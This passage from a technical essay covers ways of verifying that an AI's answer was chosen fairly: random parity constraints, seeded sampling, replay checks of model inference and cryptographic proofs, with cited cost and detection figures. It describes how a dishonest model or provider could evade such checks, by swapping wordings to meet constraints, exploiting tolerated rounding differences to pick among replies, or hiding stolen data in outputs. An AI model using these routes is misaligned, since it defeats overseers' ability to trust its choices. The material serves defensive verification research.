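Another way to shorten constraints is to include each variable with a probability below one half. Meel and Akshay (2020), in *Sparse Hashing for Scalable Approximate Model Counting*, showed that this can make counting faster while keeping strong guarantees on the estimate. But sparse constraints are worse at separating similar solutions. If each variable is included with probability q, two solutions that differ in d bits have the same parity with probability

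(1 + (1 − 2q)^d)/2.

For q = 1/2, this is always one half. For q = 1/10 and d = 2, it is 0.82.

If a solution is a choice of 20 items out of 40, swapping a chosen item for an unchosen one changes two bits, so every solution has 20 × 20 = 400 neighbours two bits away. If a solution survives 37 ordinary constraints, the average number of these neighbours that also survive is about three billionths. With 37 sparse constraints that include about four bits each, the average is 400 × 0.82^37, or about 0.26. The survivors of sparse constraints therefore tend to come in clusters of similar answers.

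A counter can tolerate some clustering, because it only needs the number of solutions in a cell to be close to the average. *Closing the Gap Between Short and Long XORs for Model Counting* (2015) shows that the estimates are reliable exactly when the constraints can break up sets of solutions of any shape, and that constraints somewhat shorter than usual can still do this. A checker who wants exactly one solution left needs more, because the 1/8 guarantee for isolation relies on pairwise independence, which sparse constraints lack. Sparse constraints save an honest answerer time, but they may let a dishonest one choose between close variants of the same answer.

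### An answerer that can only generate and test

A solver needs the checker's test as a formula. If the question asks for an essay or a plan, there usually isn't one. A language model could still write many valid answers and test each against the constraints. Each answer meets k random parity constraints with probability 1/2^k, so the model needs 2^k candidates on average, and about 4.6 times as many for a 99% chance of success. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, a study of how to verify language models' output, put the price of generating text at a few dollars per million tokens, the words or parts of words that a model produces one at a time. At $3 per million and 1,000 tokens per answer, the costs are:

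| Constraints | Candidates on average | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | $3 |
| 20 | about 1 million | $3,100 |
| 40 | about 1.1 trillion | $3.3 billion |

Invalid and repeated answers add to this. The model also can't confirm that no answer has survived, because the next candidate might pass. So even an honest model eventually has to give up without an answer.

Even 20 constraints are far too few to isolate a long text. Text from the three models that Karvonen and colleagues tested averaged roughly 0.4 to 0.7 bits of randomness per token. At that rate, a 1,000-token answer has about 390 to 740 bits, so the checker would need hundreds of constraints to leave one version. The checker could instead constrain only a short decision within the answer, but satisfying 37 constraints on a choice of 20 items out of 40 would still take about 137 billion candidates. By contrast, a solver in the benchmark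 above took about three seconds to cut a formula with even more solutions down to a small cell.

The cost also falls mainly on honest answerers. An answerer trying only to get its favourite answer accepted can use the earlier trick of swapping interchangeable wordings, solving linear equations to find a version that meets the constraints without generating more candidates. If an honest answerer did the same to save money, the constraints would no longer choose between answers.

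No well-known experiments seem to have required a language model to meet random parity constraints, or minimise random weights, in an open-ended answer. The calculations above follow from the mathematics, but how well models would handle such constraints in practice is unknown.

### Letting the checker choose the seed

Language models are bad at choosing among their answers at random, so the randomness has to come from outside the model, even though asking the model to choose would be simpler. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026), Google's Gemini models were strongly biased even when they could run a random number generator in Python. Telling them to use the current time as the seed, the number that starts the generator, helped, but the two older models didn't always follow the instruction.

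Language models already use such randomness. At each step, the model gives every possible token a score, and the software then picks one at random, favouring those with higher scores. Many systems do this with the Gumbel-max method. For each token, the software draws a random number u between 0 and 1 and calculates the noise

g = −ln(−ln u).

It multiplies the noise by the temperature, a setting that controls how random the text is. It then adds the result to the token's score and picks the token with the highest total. This resembles the isolation lemma, which also adds random numbers and takes the best total.

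Suppose the model must choose between two pairs of reviewers, each written as a single token. It gives reviewers 1 and 2 a probability of 70% and reviewers 3 and 4 a probability of 30%. At temperature 1, we can take the logarithms of these probabilities, −0.36 and −1.20, as the scores. If the noise is −0.5 for the first pair and 1.5 for the second, the totals are −0.86 and 0.30, so the software picks reviewers 3 and 4. If the noise is 0.7 and 0.4, the totals are 0.34 and −0.80, so it picks reviewers 1 and 2. Over many draws, the software picks the first pair 70% of the time.

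The seed determines all the noise, so the prompt, model, seed and sampling settings determine the whole reply, apart from rounding errors. If the checker draws the seed after the prompt is final, the answerer has only one correct reply and doesn't have to search for it. Allowing new seeds on request would carry the same risk as redraws.

### Checking a seeded reply

To test whether a provider used the right model and seed, Karvonen and colleagues feed the prompt and the finished reply through a trusted copy of the model. This gives the scores at every position in one pass, with three to five times the throughput of generating the text. They add the same noise and check whether each token in the reply has the highest total. If a token doesn't, they measure how far it fell short.

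They tried this on three open models, with 2,000 prompts and replies of up to 512 tokens. Some runs were honest but used different processors or software. Others had a deliberate fault, such as the wrong seed or a model compressed to 4 bits per number. The share of tokens that matched the checker's own choice was:

| Run | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 99% | 99% | 95–100% |
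| Compressed to 4 bits | 92% | 92% | 93% |
| Wrong seed | 76% | 79% | 85% |

Most tokens match even with the wrong seed because the model often gives one token almost all the probability, so the noise rarely changes which token is chosen. The test therefore has to combine many tokens. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, a batch of ten tokens with the wrong seed looked worse than an honest batch 87% of the time. With 100 tokens, this rose to 99.99%.

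Smaller deviations are harder to catch. When the honest runs came from several kinds of hardware, running the same model at a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 looked worse than an honest run only 77% of the time, even with 10,000 tokens. In another test, the software picked one token in a hundred at random from the two with the highest scores. The standard measure did not detect this in Qwen3-30B-A3B. A measure that focused on the largest discrepancies did, but it needed 10,000 tokens.

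That matters to a checker who worries about a single important choice. Suppose honest runs differ from the checker's at 1% of positions, with two plausible tokens at each. If the checker excuses these differences, the answerer can choose between two tokens at about five places in a 500-token reply, which allows about 32 different replies. These may differ in more than a few words, because each token depends on the ones before it.

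### Removing the rounding errors

Honest runs differ because computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. With four significant digits, (1000 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 1000, while 1000 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 1001. Graphics processors add many numbers in parallel, in an order that depends on the hardware, the software and how many requests they handle together. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test in which one model received the same prompt 1,000 times and produced 80 different replies, even though the software always picked the token with the highest score.

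*Re-feeding Is Not Replaying* (Matteson, 2026) tested vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, by sending it the same batches of requests twice with the same seeds. The test continuations started at points where the model's two leading tokens had similar scores. Even without random sampling, 2–14% of them diverged between the two runs within 32 tokens. Every result matched exactly when vLLM used a mode that adds numbers in the same order whatever else is in the batch. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) reports that one implementation of this approach reduced processing speed by about 20%, though the developer DeepSeek says its own version causes very little slowdown.

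Cankaya found that the special mode isn't necessary if the checker knows the exact hardware, software and batch size. The results were then identical to the last bit, except with a few routines that add numbers in an unpredictable order. The text of the other requests in the batch made no difference. He also wrote a program that reproduces the processors' rounding on an ordinary computer, and used it to predict every bit of a complete pass through a small model. In *Hawkeye* (2026), Badash, Boneh and colleagues did the same for the matrix multiplications that make up most of the computation.

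*EigenAI* (2026) reports identical results across 10,000 runs on two machines with the same type of processor. A different type of processor changed the scores by about one part in ten million. With exact replay, the checker can reject any mismatch, so the answerer loses the choices it had when the checker allowed for rounding errors. But exact replay requires recording much more than the seed. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) lists more than a dozen other items, including the order of requests and the contents of the cache, and warns that even a complete record doesn't guarantee an exact match.

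### When the checker can't rerun the model

All these tests require a copy of the model, so only its developer can run them unless the model is open.

The provider could instead prove that it ran the model correctly. In *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), the provider divides the calculation into chunks and commits to the values at every boundary. The checker then picks some chunks at random, and the provider proves that those are correct. For the small model TinyLlama, with a context of at most eight tokens, proving every chunk took about 21 minutes and checking the proof took 18 seconds. Proving the two end chunks and five random ones took under five minutes, but any given faulty chunk between the ends had only an 11% chance of being picked.

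### What the seed leaves unchanged

Neither replay nor a proof changes the probabilities that the model assigns to its answers. The seed selects fairly according to those probabilities, not equally among all the valid answers. Suppose training has led the model to name reviewers 1 and 2 with a probability of 95%. Then 19 out of 20 seeds produce that pair, and every reply passes the test because the model, prompt and seed are all correct. When parity constraints isolate one of the six pairs, they isolate this pair only a sixth of the time. If a model reasons before it answers, different seeds may also change the wording of its reasoning without changing its choice.

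Seeded sampling protects against someone who interferes with the model's output after training. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues use it in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) to detect servers that hide stolen data in ordinary replies. They note that it does not protect against harmful output when that output is the model's intended behaviour.
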